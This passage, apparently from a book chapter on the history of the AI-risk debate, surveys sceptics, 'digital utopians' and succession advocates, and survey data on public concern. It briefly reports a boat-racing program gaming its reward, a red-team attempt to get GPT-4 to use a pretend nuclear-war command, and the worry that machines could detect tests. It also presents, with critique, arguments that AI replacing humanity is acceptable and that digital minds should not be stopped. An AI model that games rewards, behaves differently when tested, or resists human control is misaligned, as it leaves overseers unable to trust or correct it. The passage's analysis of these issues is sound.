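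Naam's calculation can be redone by giving the team an intelligence of 1 and its first machine an intelligence of 2. Under his square law, designing that machine has a difficulty of 2², or 4. If a mind of intelligence *I* can manage *I* times as much as the team in the same time, it can design a successor with an intelligence of √(4*I*). The machines then score 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4 without reaching it. Naam was wrong that the second machine would be worse than the first, but he was right that his square law leads to no explosion, though nobody has measured whether the law is true.

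### A disagreement inside Microsoft

Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, mentioned the concern that people might lose control of some kinds of intelligence in a video marking an award for his work, and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported this on 28 January 2015, the day of Gates's session on Reddit. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* presented the two men as disagreeing in its headline.

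They disagreed less than the headline suggested. Horvitz thought machines might even become conscious, and his laboratory put more than a quarter of its attention and resources into AI. He was confident because he expected people to be "very proactive" about how they used such systems, which meant taking the precautions that the people giving the warning wanted. The risk he took seriously was to privacy, since programs that combine scattered data can infer things their users never disclosed. In May 2023 he and Gates both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

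### Overpopulation on Mars

The sceptics' most quoted line came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview reposted on 27 February 2015 in *The case against killer robots* (Siegel, 2015), Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said settlers there might suffer terribly from crowding and pollution in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

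Ng had a technical reason for thinking the problem was distant. As Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports, he said that programs translating between English and Chinese had gone through nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human learning must work very differently, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He said dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, but added that he didn't know.

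The observation about data has held up well, since language models still need vastly more text than a child hears. But translation improved enormously over the next few years without anyone discovering how people learn. Engineers did find new methods, most importantly the transformer, but it took them two years rather than hundreds.

The Mars comparison implies that the danger is remote and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author, disputed both claims. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. This comparison is closer because companies were already spending heavily to build general AI. If safety research takes decades, it may be urgent now even if the danger is forty years away.

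Ng's second claim was the better one in early 2015, when it was hard to say what a safety researcher should work on, but it soon became outdated. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and several colleagues at Google, OpenAI and universities published a list of problems that they could study in existing systems, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because its instructions never mentioned vases. That December OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Researchers could learn from this harmless case of a machine pursuing a badly specified goal without waiting for a superintelligence.

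### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He explained why in an essay for Edge, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), arguing that people judge machines as they judge one another. Someone who plays chess superbly can usually also explain a move and teach a beginner. A chess program that beats the world champion can do neither, and does not know that it is playing a game.

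Brooks's other example was a network that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that also knows roughly where the baby is and how babies are put together, but the network of 2014 contained neither kind of information. It might label a grotesque collage of eyes and feet a baby, and it was useless for showing a robot where to hold the bottle. Brooks wrote that going from such a program to fears of machines conquering humanity was like seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives were just around the corner.

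Brooks's objection explains the mistake Musk later made with AlphaGo well, but it is less reliable as a forecast, because engineers can set to work on each missing ability. By 2017 researchers at Facebook had published a network that drew accurate outlines around the objects in a photograph. Today's general models can explain a chess opening to a beginner, with some mistakes. No robot on sale can yet feed and change a baby. Brooks had admitted that nobody knew how hard the remaining research would be, which is difficult to reconcile with his verdict that the fears were "not even remotely well grounded".

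In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about both the power of robots and the loss of jobs. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) highlighted his response to a claim that robots would soon take over most maintenance work. Brooks replied that no robots were doing those jobs and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing them.

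Another of the seven mistakes was to treat future technology as magic. The online magazine Inverse gave the example of Johannes Gutenberg with a Kindle. Knowing nothing of batteries, he might assume that it would display its pages for ever, as a printed book does. People who imagine a superintelligence also don't know what would limit it. That is a fair criticism of Bostrom's planet-sized counting device, but people who don't know the limits also have little reason to assume that those limits will keep them safe.

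### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", which the magazine published in April 2017. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than people. He thought human minds were also specialised, for survival on this planet, and he expected engineers to produce many kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others.

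Kelly also denied that thought alone could solve most problems, since experiments take time however fast the thinker. He called the contrary belief "thinkism".

In *Human Compatible*, Russell answered the main objection, that intelligence has no single scale. Chimpanzees may beat people at some tests of short-term memory, but this has done them little good in a world that people run. The warning also doesn't depend on a single scale. If one pupil gets higher marks than another in every subject, we can rank them without deciding how much each subject should count. The claim that a machine is better than people at nearly every intellectual task is equally clear, whether or not it is true.

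Kelly's argument is much stronger for machines that are ahead of people in some subjects and behind in others, as AI is in 2026. There may never be a particular day when computers pass people.

### Zuckerberg and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg first tried to change Musk's mind in private. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2018 that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner at his Palo Alto home in November 2014, a few weeks after Musk's remark about the demon. Two of Facebook's leading AI researchers came to help persuade Musk, but they failed. One of them, Yann LeCun, recalled that Musk told the group he genuinely believed AI was dangerous.

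The quarrel became public on 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk addressed the state governors. Zuckerberg was answering questions on Facebook Live when a viewer mentioned a recent interview with Musk and asked what he thought about AI. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand the "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He found such talk negative and "in some ways" thought it "pretty irresponsible".

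Zuckerberg expected AI to improve people's lives greatly within five to ten years by diagnosing disease and preventing car crashes. He accepted that people can use any technology for harm and that its makers must be careful. But he found the case for slowing down "really questionable", because slowing down would delay those benefits.

Musk replied on Twitter two days later but gave no argument: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." The same day, Zuckerberg congratulated his researchers on winning a prize for a new image-recognition network design. He wrote that better methods improve everything at once, from medical diagnosis and self-driving cars to Facebook's news feed.

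The two men were mostly talking about different machines. Zuckerberg's examples were narrow, near-term systems, while Musk feared a general AI that did not exist. Well over a million people die on the world's roads every year, so delaying safer cars would mean more deaths, but a regulator could in principle restrict general AI without delaying the cars. Zuckerberg's remark about the prize suggests why this would be difficult in practice. If the same methods improve every system, a rule aimed at the dangerous ones will tend to slow the useful ones as well.

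### Jack Ma and Musk in Shanghai

On 29 August 2019 Musk spoke with Jack Ma on stage at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Ma said he did not think AI was a threat, because people were smart enough to learn how to deal with it. Musk replied, "I don't know, man, that's like, famous last words."

Ma distinguished being clever from being wise. He thought computers could be clever, but people were "much smarter" because they had invented computers, and he had "never seen a computer invent a human being." AlphaGo did not trouble him. People had invented Go to play with each other, and he saw no more point in playing it against a computer than in racing a car on foot.

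Musk said he very much disagreed. He thought researchers' biggest mistake was to believe they were intelligent, because compared with future AI they were not. He also said that people exchange perhaps a few hundred bits of information a second while computers can exchange a trillion, so human speech would sound to a computer like slow whale song.

Ma and Musk disagreed just as much about work. Ma welcomed the prospect of AI cutting the working week to three four-hour days, and thought people would find new things to do. Musk expected AI to make jobs "kind of pointless". He thought writing AI software would probably be the last job to go, and that AI would eventually write its own.

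Ma's central argument fails because inventors regularly make things that outperform them at the intended task, as the car in his example does. He was more convincing when he said that people need not measure their lives by contests with machines, but Musk had not denied this. Musk offered hardly any evidence about when machines that could out-think people would arrive. Ma retired as Alibaba's chairman twelve days later. In September 2025 the company's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual conference that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

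### The Luddite award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, used to give a mock prize, the Luddite award, for holding back progress. It invited the public to choose the winner from a list of nominees. In January 2016 it announced that the 2015 award had gone to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, naming Musk and Hawking.

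The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, did not think either man was personally a Luddite, but he objected to the effect of their words. He argued that frightening stories scare politicians and the public, which erodes support for research and delays technology that would raise productivity and wages. He acknowledged the irony that few people invested as much in AI as Musk, but said that talk of summoning the demon "takes us two steps back".

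This prediction could at least be tested, and events went against it. Private investment in AI rose enormously over the next decade. Musk and Altman had announced OpenAI the month before the award, partly out of fear. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the danger, had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind find funding. A machine that might be powerful enough to end the world also sounds valuable, so the warnings may well have attracted more money than they drove away.

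### The charge of distraction

Ng's more serious complaint, which he made to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), was that people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash a much bigger issue, the loss of jobs. He had been making the point for two years, including in March 2016, when *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported on one of his talks. He expected software to displace workers in all kinds of fields, and faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. He did not want to stop this, though, and told The Ringer (2017) that he hoped AI would relieve people of mental drudgery as the Industrial Revolution had relieved them of much physical drudgery.

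Ng's two positions are in tension. Software that displaces people in all kinds of fields has to be good at all kinds of work, and the executives were predicting machines with much the same range of ability. Someone who expects such software within a working lifetime has less reason to think dangerous machines are centuries away.

Other critics were more concerned about unfair decisions. In June 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom a machine predator might be the biggest threat, but that people who already faced discrimination had more immediate problems. A month earlier the news organisation ProPublica had examined a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who were not charged with another crime within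 two years, the program had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

The program's maker replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both findings can be true, and researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score cannot in general be fair by both standards. The program helped to decide who stayed in jail, though it was quite simple and could not out-think anyone.

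These harms were real, but it doesn't follow that talk of extinction made people ignore them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether it did in a 2025 paper. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained their greater concerns. This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't draw the public's attention away from these harms, but the experiment measured opinions just after reading, so it cannot show how legislators divide their time or how charities divide their money.

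### Where the sceptics stand now

Zuckerberg has moved furthest. His timetable has changed completely since the barbecue, though his policy has hardly changed. In July 2025 he published a letter saying that Meta (formerly Facebook) had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. "Developing superintelligence is now in sight," he wrote. He wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence, and acknowledged that the technology would raise "novel safety concerns". He still opposes slowing down. In September 2026, when the heads of other AI companies were calling for a more measured pace, he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

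Ng has changed his view less. In late 2023 he described trying to get GPT-4 to kill everyone by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war and then asking it to cut carbon emissions, but it never used the command. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-4, but Bostrom's argument was about machines capable enough to detect when they are being tested. In late 2025 Ng still thought AGI was decades away. He has since proposed a test for it, in which a computer would have to learn a job and do it as well as a skilled person for several days.

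Brooks has changed his mind least. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) called the present excitement the craziest he had seen in fifty years in the field. He had said that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and that someone had already published the key idea. Both predictions came true with language models, though he admits he had no idea what the thing would be. He had also expected newspapers to be announcing the end of the deep learning era by 2020, but language models are deep networks, and they have made deep learning far more important than it was then.

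Brooks's predictions about robots have done better. He wrote that no robot able to find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, including its stairs, would appear before 2026, even in a laboratory. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in the summer of 2026, reported that no such robot had yet been demonstrated. He does not expect an AI system with a continuous existence like a mouse's before 2030, or a robot as attentive as a dog before 2048.

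Brooks now blames most bad forecasts on people confusing processes that run at different speeds. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, he allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to mature, often another twenty for software to spread, and more than fifty for a technology to reshape the economy, while hype can build up in months. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these periods, he replied that people always think their own time is different. His examples are good, but they all involve technologies that people had to install and improve by themselves. The dispute is over whether AI can do part of that work, so past cases cannot settle it.

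His short-range forecasts about office work look less secure. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as writing in January 2025 that the world was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists with programs. Both jobs still exist, but a year after that forecast he wrote of "real progress" in coding assistants, which he had found little use for when he first tried ChatGPT.

LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He thinks text leaves out most of what a small child learns by watching the world, such as what happens to a cup pushed off a table, and that a machine has to predict such things before it can plan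 sensibly. He is trying to build systems that learn this from video and other sensory data. His objection is therefore to the method, and if his own works, machines will still become as intelligent as people.

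## The view that being surpassed would be no disaster

Ng and Brooks were calm because they thought superhuman machines were very far off. Others in the industry expected such machines within decades and looked forward to them. Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, calls them "digital utopians" and says they agreed with the sceptics on little except that nobody should worry. Most of the utopians expected human-level AI within 20 to 100 years, close to the range Altman considered in 2015.

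Their optimism combines three claims: that people will share in the gains, that people will merge with the machines, and that it does not matter if machines replace people. Each claim needs a different argument. Someone who thinks replacement is acceptable, for example, hardly needs to show that people will share in the gains.

### Ray Kurzweil

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 to work on software that understands language. He had been predicting since 1999 that a computer would match human intelligence by 2029. To pass his test, a machine had to hold a long typed conversation without judges being able to tell it from a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029.

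Kurzweil expected people to keep up afterwards. He thought that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect its outer layer to remote computers, so that a person could draw on extra thinking power much as a phone draws on a data centre. He forecast that this would multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. He kept both dates in a 2024 book.

Kurzweil relied heavily on his record of predictions. He had graded his 147 predictions about 2009 himself, and he told Lev-Ram (2017) in an interview, *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn't Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, that 86% of them had been correct. He mentioned one miss, self-driving cars, which were still experimental in 2009.

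Kurzweil granted that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were "potentially existential risks". They are nearly the same three technologies that Joy had come to fear after their talk in the hotel bar. Kurzweil answered that fire has always burned down houses as well as warming them, and that on the whole technology has helped people more than it has hurt them. That is true so far, but it is weak evidence about a disaster that could happen only once, because any civilisation still able to look back over its history has survived everything up to then.

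### Masayoshi Son

Masayoshi Son, who founded the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, predicted on 27 February 2017 that a single computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years, The Japan Times (2017) reported. He was speaking at the mobile phone industry's annual congress in Barcelona. He said people would have such chips in their shoes. "We will be less than our shoes," Futurism quoted him as saying, "And we are stepping on them."

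Son's figure of 10,000 is hard to take literally. IQ ranks people against one another, with the average at 100 and about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. A score of 10,000 is 660 steps of 15 points above the average, while the cleverest of eight billion people should be only about six steps above it. The figure therefore means little more than "far cleverer than anyone". According to Fortune (2017), Son also predicted that in 2018 the "brain cells" in a chip, presumably its transistors, would outnumber the neurons in a human brain. Like Altman's sums about signals, this prediction covers hardware but not software.

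Son used the forecast to explain his spending. SoftBank had just paid $32 billion for ARM, a British chip designer, and he expected ARM to deliver about a trillion chips over 20 years. He was also raising a fund of nearly $100 billion. The Kurzweil Library's *Billionaire Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son plans to invest in singularity* (2017) quotes him as saying, "I truly believe it's coming, that's why I'm in a hurry." Raising that much money gave him an obvious reason to predict a revolution, though the purchase of ARM suggests that he believed the prediction.

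Son gave much less detail about why the result would be good. He hoped that superintelligent robots might prevent disasters such as nuclear war, Fierce Network reported, and he thought people could be partners with them, according to Sabin's *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*. But a machine able to stop governments from fighting could presumably overrule them on other matters too. Son has grown more enthusiastic. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders, "I think I was born to realize ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, according to Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025). SoftBank has since become one of the largest investors in OpenAI.

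### Larry Page's quarrel with Elon Musk

Larry Page, co-founder of Google and its chief executive until 2015, had more power over the future of AI than Kurzweil or Son. Most of what outsiders know about his opinion comes from an argument at a party.

Tegmark describes a party he attended, given by Musk and his then wife in Napa Valley, California, on 18 July 2015. After cocktails, he writes, Page and Musk began a debate that lasted into the early hours as a growing circle of guests listened. Page argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. He also thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that "AI paranoia" would delay all this, or that the military would take AI over.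 Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him "specieist", meaning someone who treats a form of life as inferior because it is made of silicon.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two of the guests for *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation. They also report the insult, and add that Page expected people to merge with machines eventually. He thought many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best one would win.

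Musk gave his version under oath in April 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI that Vox Media reports he lost. He testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives," according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk called this insane, and Page then called him a "speciesist".

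Tegmark published the insult nearly nine years before the trial, so it does not depend on Musk's memory, but the remark about extinction does. Neither Tegmark nor the *New York Times* reports Page as saying that human extinction would be fine, and to Tegmark he sounded confident of a good outcome. Someone who expects the best intelligence to win a contest for resources might well say what Musk remembers, since people could be among the losers, but that does not show that Page said it. Page does not appear to have given his own account in public.

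Tegmark also had reason to favor Musk, who had promised $10 million to Tegmark's Future of Life Institute that January. Still, Tegmark describes Page with affection and presents Page's case more persuasively than Musk has.

The accounts also differ about dates. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Musk and Page may have argued more than once. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the 2015 party, while Musk testified that Page cut him off for hiring Ilya Sutskever away from Google at the end of that year.

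Musk also told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. Only Musk can know how much the insult moved him, but he also had other motives. Metz and colleagues report that he had invested in DeepMind and was angry at losing it to Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk's ultimate concern was beating Google.

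### Whether people would share in the gains

Kurzweil made the best case for this view in his 2017 interview. In 1900, he said, 38% of workers were on farms and 25% in factories, and by 2015 the figures were 2% and 9%. A forecaster who predicted this in 1900 would have terrified people, and could not have reassured them by naming the new jobs because they had not been invented yet. Kurzweil expected the same to happen again. He admitted that this creates "a difficult political issue", since people can see that lorry drivers will lose their work but can't yet say what new jobs will replace it.

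The comparison with farm mechanization is flawed because farm workers could move into jobs that tractors could not do, such as bookkeeping. If machines out-think people at nearly everything, they can do most of the new jobs as well.

Economists have a partial reply. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten contracts or 100 letters, and a person can write one contract or 50 letters. The machine is better at both, but if the person spends the hour writing 50 letters, the machine has half an hour free to write five more contracts, so its owner gains by hiring the person. People can therefore keep working alongside machines that are better at everything, as long as machine time is scarce.

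In the same example, no owner would pay a person more for an hour's work than it costs to rent another machine for half an hour. If that rent falls below the price of food, the person cannot live on the wage, which is the danger Bostrom described to Miles.

People could still live well without wages if they owned the machines or taxed those who did. An economy with superhuman workers might be rich enough to support everyone generously on a small share of its output. But this requires governments that can still collect the tax and machines that still obey their owners. Otherwise, people could end up like the pets in Wozniak's cheerful forecast, sharing in the household's wealth with no say in how much they get.

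### Whether people could merge with machines

Musk had warned about superintelligence as publicly as anyone, but he settled on much the same remedy as Kurzweil. At a conference in June 2016, he said people would be like house cats at best compared with a superintelligent machine, and suggested adding a digital layer to the brain. He founded Neuralink that year to develop brain implants, and its existence became public in March 2017.

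Musk argued that people take in a great deal through their eyes but can answer only slowly, by talking or moving their fingers. He hoped that a fast enough connection would make AI an extension of each person's will, leaving no separate machine for people to lose control of. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk still described Neuralink's goal in court as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

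Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, learned to move a cursor by imagining his hand moving. That spring the company reported that he could convey about eight bits (yes-or-no choices) of information a second. Its engineers did slightly better with an ordinary mouse. The implant is wonderful for someone who cannot use a mouse, but it doesn't yet give a healthy person anything new.

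A faster implant might not help much either. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister used tasks such as typing and video games to estimate that people act on only about ten bits of information a second. They argue that thought, though harder to measure, runs at about the same pace. If they are right, the brain is the slow part, and a faster connection will not speed it up.

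In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander argued that a calculator inside the head is not much better than one in the hand, and that a real merger with machines would mean rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it might no longer be the same person's brain. He also doubted that a merged mind would keep up with machines alone. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but the programs then improved until the human added nothing.

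Alexander overstates his case when he says that people have never merged with their tools. Tegmark points to pacemakers and artificial knees, and cochlear implants send sound signals straight to the nerve. But these devices replace something the body has lost and don't make their owners more capable than other people, whereas Musk and Kurzweil were offering merger as a way to keep pace with rapidly improving machines.

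Kurzweil's dates add to the difficulty, because he expected human-level machines in 2029 and the robots in the brain some years later. If Good was right about the intelligence explosion, the machines could be far ahead before anyone could merge with them. Kurzweil would answer that progress is smooth and there will be time for people to merge, but then the safety of doing so depends on a slow takeoff, which he has to establish separately.

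### Whether it matters if people are replaced

Page may not have held this view as Musk described it, but others have stated it openly. Tegmark traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* (1988) treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on learning by trial and error, asked in a 2015 talk whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. According to Lovely's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Sutton said in 2023 that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession".

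According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Sutton explained his view in an interview for David A. Price's 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay. He saw nothing sacred about human beings and pointed out that most species go extinct. He also asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and long-standing critic of Silicon Valley, told the *Journal* that few people in the industry think this way but that they hold influential positions, though he offered no count.

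The comparison with children has some force. Parents accept that their children will outlive them and live differently, and most would think it monstrous to control a grown son or daughter permanently. If a machine could suffer and hope as people do, the fact that it was made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore it. Musk now seems to accept part of this. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as writing in October 2026 that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok".

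But children seldom kill their parents, and they grow up with many of their parents' feelings. Musk used the same comparison at the trial to support the opposite conclusion. He said that nobody can control a very clever child who has grown up, so the parents should instil good values first. A machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would resemble a child only in that people had made it.

Alexander asks what would be lost if the successor had no inner experience. Nothing guarantees that a machine able to outcompete people would feel anything, make art or be curious about questions that did not serve its goal. At the party, Page had dismissed the question of machine consciousness as a red herring. But the question is central to his position, because it is hard to see who would be better off in a digital future that no one was there to enjoy.

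Suppose, however, that the machines are conscious and wiser than people. Alexander imagines an equally admirable alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and he bets that even Page would side with the humans. People have a right not to be killed, no matter who would replace them, and defending that right is no more prejudiced than Native Americans' resistance to colonists was. Sutton could reply that he means a gradual succession, in which people die out peacefully or choose to step aside. That future is much easier to accept, but it would happen only if the machines were willing to wait.

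The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, another supporter of succession, says the aim should be a "worthy successor" to humankind, which implies that some successors would not be worthy. Someone therefore has to decide what would make a machine worthy and check that it is, before it is too powerful to refuse. Alexander argues that this takes the same work as building a machine that people could trust to decide their fate.

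## How seriously the press, the public, researchers and governments took it

Whether people discussed the warning, believed it and acted on it are separate questions. The evidence from the 2010s is strongest on discussion, because newspaper articles and tweets are easy to count. Polls give a rough idea of what people believed, and grants and laws show what they did.

### The press and social media

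Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft research chief who did not expect people to lose control of AI, also helped measure how often the *New York Times* raised the possibility. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) draws on more than three million *Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016. Fast and Horvitz found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three people to read each one. The readers rated how optimistic the paragraph was and ticked any hopes or concerns it mentioned on a fixed list. The list included "loss of control", with Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, as an example.

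Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009, more than four years before Musk's first widely reported remarks. Over the period studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Worry about jobs also grew sharply, while complaints that AI was making too little progress had peaked in 1988.

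The tripling started from a very low base, as the readers found loss of control in only 231 paragraphs over thirty years of the newspaper, or fewer than eight a year. Some of those were probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern even if only one of the three readers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs were false alarms. Requiring two readers to agree would have removed these but missed 41% of the real cases.

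Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on the marked paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control rose there too, so one newspaper's editorial habits don't fully explain the trend. But Reddit's users may not have reached the idea independently, since many were discussing what they had read in the news.

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, tried to find out where the alarm came from by studying tweets from 2007 to 2018. They used a theory called the social amplification of risk. According to the theory, the people and organisations that pass on news of a hazard can exaggerate it or play it down, so a minor accident can cause panic while a serious danger goes unnoticed. Neri and Cozman found that Twitter users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that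 this association became popular only after the last quarter of 2014. They attribute the change to experts who spoke out, because no disaster had occurred.

Musk's remark about the demon and Hawking's BBC interview both came in the last quarter of 2014. Neither man was an AI researcher, so "experts" is a loose term for the most prominent voices. Timing alone doesn't prove that their remarks caused the alarm, and Bostrom's book and Google's purchase of DeepMind had also made news that year. But Neri and Cozman's explanation is the most plausible, since it is hard to think of anything else in late 2014 that would have made so many people talk about extinction. They count new companies and institutes among the effects of the alarm, and OpenAI, announced a year later, is the obvious example.

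None of this shows how many people were persuaded, because a tweet ridiculing Musk also links AI with extinction. Manikonda and Kambhampati (2018), who suspected that the media were listening to "a few people with outsized megaphones", studied the tone of tweets in *Tweeting AI*. They used hashtags such as #ai and #bigdata to collect about 200,000 different tweets from 33,000 users, and compared them with tweets from 9,851 people whose Twitter biographies suggested that they were AI experts. A program counted positive and negative words. Positive words were much more common than negative ones in both groups, by a wider margin than is usual on Twitter.

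Manikonda and Kambhampati's figures hardly support their other conclusion, that the experts were more negative than everyone else. The experts scored 0.60 for negative words, compared with about 0.25 for the other users, but they also scored 3.25 for positive words, compared with 0.82. They therefore used more than five positive words for each negative one, while the other users used just over three. The "lay" users were also not very typical of the public. Their most common occupations included manager, entrepreneur and consultant, and people who tweet with #bigdata are often promoting a product or service. The study shows, unsurprisingly, that people with a professional interest in AI were mostly cheerful about it in public.

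### The public

In the spring of 2015, soon after Wozniak's pessimistic interview, the Monmouth University Poll asked 1,005 American adults by telephone how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. It found that 44% were worried, including 16% who were very worried, and 55% were not.

The other answers in the poll suggest that Musk and Hawking had little to do with that 44%. Only 12% of the people polled had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and they were about as worried as those who had heard nothing. Distrust of thinking machines was also much older than the warning. In a 1987 poll, 39% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, and 42% did when asked the same question in 2015. The share expecting mostly good changed more, falling from 20% to 11%.

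Worry was also more common among people with less education. It affected 54% of those who had not gone beyond high school, compared with 28% of college graduates. Kate Crawford complained that superintelligence was a fear for affluent white men, which describes the people who gave the warning fairly well but not the people who were frightened.

Some poll questions drew much more alarming answers than others. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), half of the 2,200 people in a 2017 Morning Consult poll agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. The statement's wording was close to Musk's, and people tend to agree with statements they are shown in surveys. In the same poll, 51% supported AI research, which would be surprising if half the country seriously expected AI to wipe out humanity.

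The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe carried out the most thorough survey of the decade for GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford. Zhang told the Future of Life Institute that they questioned 2,000 American adults in June 2018. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* defines the term as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person does each of them. The median respondent thought there was a 54% chance of this by 2028 and a 70% chance by 2038, far earlier than most researchers expected. In the survey, 34% thought the long-run effect on humanity would be harmful, including 12% who thought it would be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction. About a quarter expected it to be good, and 18% didn't know.

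Most Americans therefore seem to have accepted the prediction, and about a third of them seem to have agreed that such machines would be dangerous. Yet they showed little alarm. At the start of the survey, each person estimated how likely and how damaging several of 15 global risks, such as cyberattacks and extreme weather, would be over the next ten years. AI ranked near the bottom on both measures. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* suggests either that people did not see AI as much of a danger or that they expected the danger to come after those ten years.

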